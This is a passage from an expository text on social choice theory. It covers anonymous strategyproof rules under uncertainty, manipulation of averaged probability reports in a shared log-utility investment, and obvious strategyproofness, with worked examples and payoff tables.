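The quasi-dictatorial rule is anonymous even though one person may decide alone, because anyone could be the only person who prefers films. Under the dyadic rule, people vote to have their preferred activity in the weather they think more likely, so beach lovers who expect cloud vote the same way as park lovers who expect sun.

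Another of Bahel's examples, with the friends' activities filled in, shows how an iso-filtering rule discourages lying. If nobody prefers films, the group always plays volleyball, and if three or more friends do, it always watches films.

| Number who prefer films | Rain | Snow | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, and some volleyball fan thinks snow likelier than rain | films | volleyball | volleyball |
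| One, and no volleyball fan thinks so | volleyball | films | volleyball |
| Two, and at least one of them thinks snow likelier than wind | films | films | volleyball |
| Two, and neither thinks so | films | volleyball | films |

Suppose one person prefers films and a volleyball fan considers pretending to prefer them too. If the fan lies, the group will watch films in the rain and in one other kind of weather. If the group was going to watch films in the rain anyway, the lie only adds films in the other weather. If it was going to watch them in the snow instead, every volleyball fan must think rain more likely than snow, so the liar must also believe that lying makes films more likely.

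An anonymous rule limits the outcomes the group can choose. If the designer has picked the beach and the park as the options for sunny weather, the group will not go skydiving on a sunny day, even if all ten friends would like that best.

The conflict between anonymity and unanimity depends on voters maximising expected utility. *Ambiguous Social Choice Functions* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2021) considers voters who ignore probabilities and judge an act by its worst possible outcome, breaking ties by the second worst, and so on. For such voters, a rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if the possible outcomes of the chosen act are exactly the favourites of a fixed group of voters. If the group includes everyone, the rule can be anonymous. A voter who lies removes their own favourite from the possible outcomes, unless someone else shares it, and may add something they like less. This deters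 lying only because these voters treat a one-in-a-million chance of a bad outcome like a near certainty.

### Reporting beliefs about a shared investment

People can have reasons to lie even when they all want the same outcome. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* gives an example in which two people jointly divide one unit of wealth between an asset that pays off in state 1 and one that pays off in state 2. The utility of wealth is its logarithm, so the best share to put in the first asset equals the probability of state 1. The group sets this share to the average of the two reported probabilities.

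| True probabilities of state 1 | Honest average | Reports in equilibrium | Average in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 70% | 100% and 20% | 60% |
| 80% and 30% | 55% | 100% and 0% | 50% |

In equilibrium, neither person can gain by changing only their own report. In the first row, each pulls the average towards their own opinion until one of them can exaggerate no further. Their reports end up 80 points apart, although their opinions differ by only 20. The equilibrium average is always the median of the two true probabilities and one-half. For n people, it is the median of their true probabilities and the fractions 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to (n − 1)/n.

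With two people, the group could use this median directly and ask for honest reports. Each person is worse off the further the group's probability moves from their own in either direction. In the first row, the median would be 60%. The person who believes 80% could change it only by reporting less than 60%, which would move the median further from 80%.

Ann and Bob's exchange does not help with this investment, because money set aside for state 1 is not available in state 2. One person cannot decide how much the group has in one state without limiting what the other can choose. If there were no budget limit and the possible amounts had a maximum, the problem would be trivial, because everyone would want the largest amount in every state.

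### When honesty has to be obvious

Even under a strategyproof rule, people may not realise that honesty is best. To see this, Ann has to compare honesty with lying for each report Bob might make. Esponda and Vespa's experiments with Ellsberg's urn suggest that many people find this kind of reasoning difficult.

In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard, *obvious strategyproofness*. Society may ask people questions one at a time, in any order. Whenever someone answers, the worst result that could follow from honesty must be at least as good for them as the best result that could follow from a lie. A person can then see that honesty is best without reasoning about the others case by case.

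Ann and Bob's exchange does not meet this standard. Suppose the town already knows their beliefs, so Ann will decide if the weather is dry, which she thinks is 70% likely. She values the library at 1, the centre at 0.6 and the pool at 0, and must name her favourite before she knows Bob's.

| Ann names | Bob's favourite is the pool | Bob's favourite is the library |
|---|---|---|
| Library (true) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
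| Centre (false) | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Ann does better by reporting honestly in both columns, so the rule is strategyproof. But her best result from lying, 0.72, is better than her worst result from honesty, 0.70. Asking Bob first would remove this problem for Ann, but Bob would then face it if he liked the centre nearly as much as his favourite.

Panda and Pramanik prove that no order of questions solves the problem. Whenever two people each decide in some state, one of them must be the first to give an answer that affects the result. At that point, the other person's favourite might be the outcome the first person likes least or the one they like best. If the first person's second choice is close enough to their favourite, the best possible result of lying is better for them than the worst possible result of honesty. A unanimous rule can therefore be obviously strategyproof only if a single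 person, a dictator, decides in every state and so always gets whatever they name.
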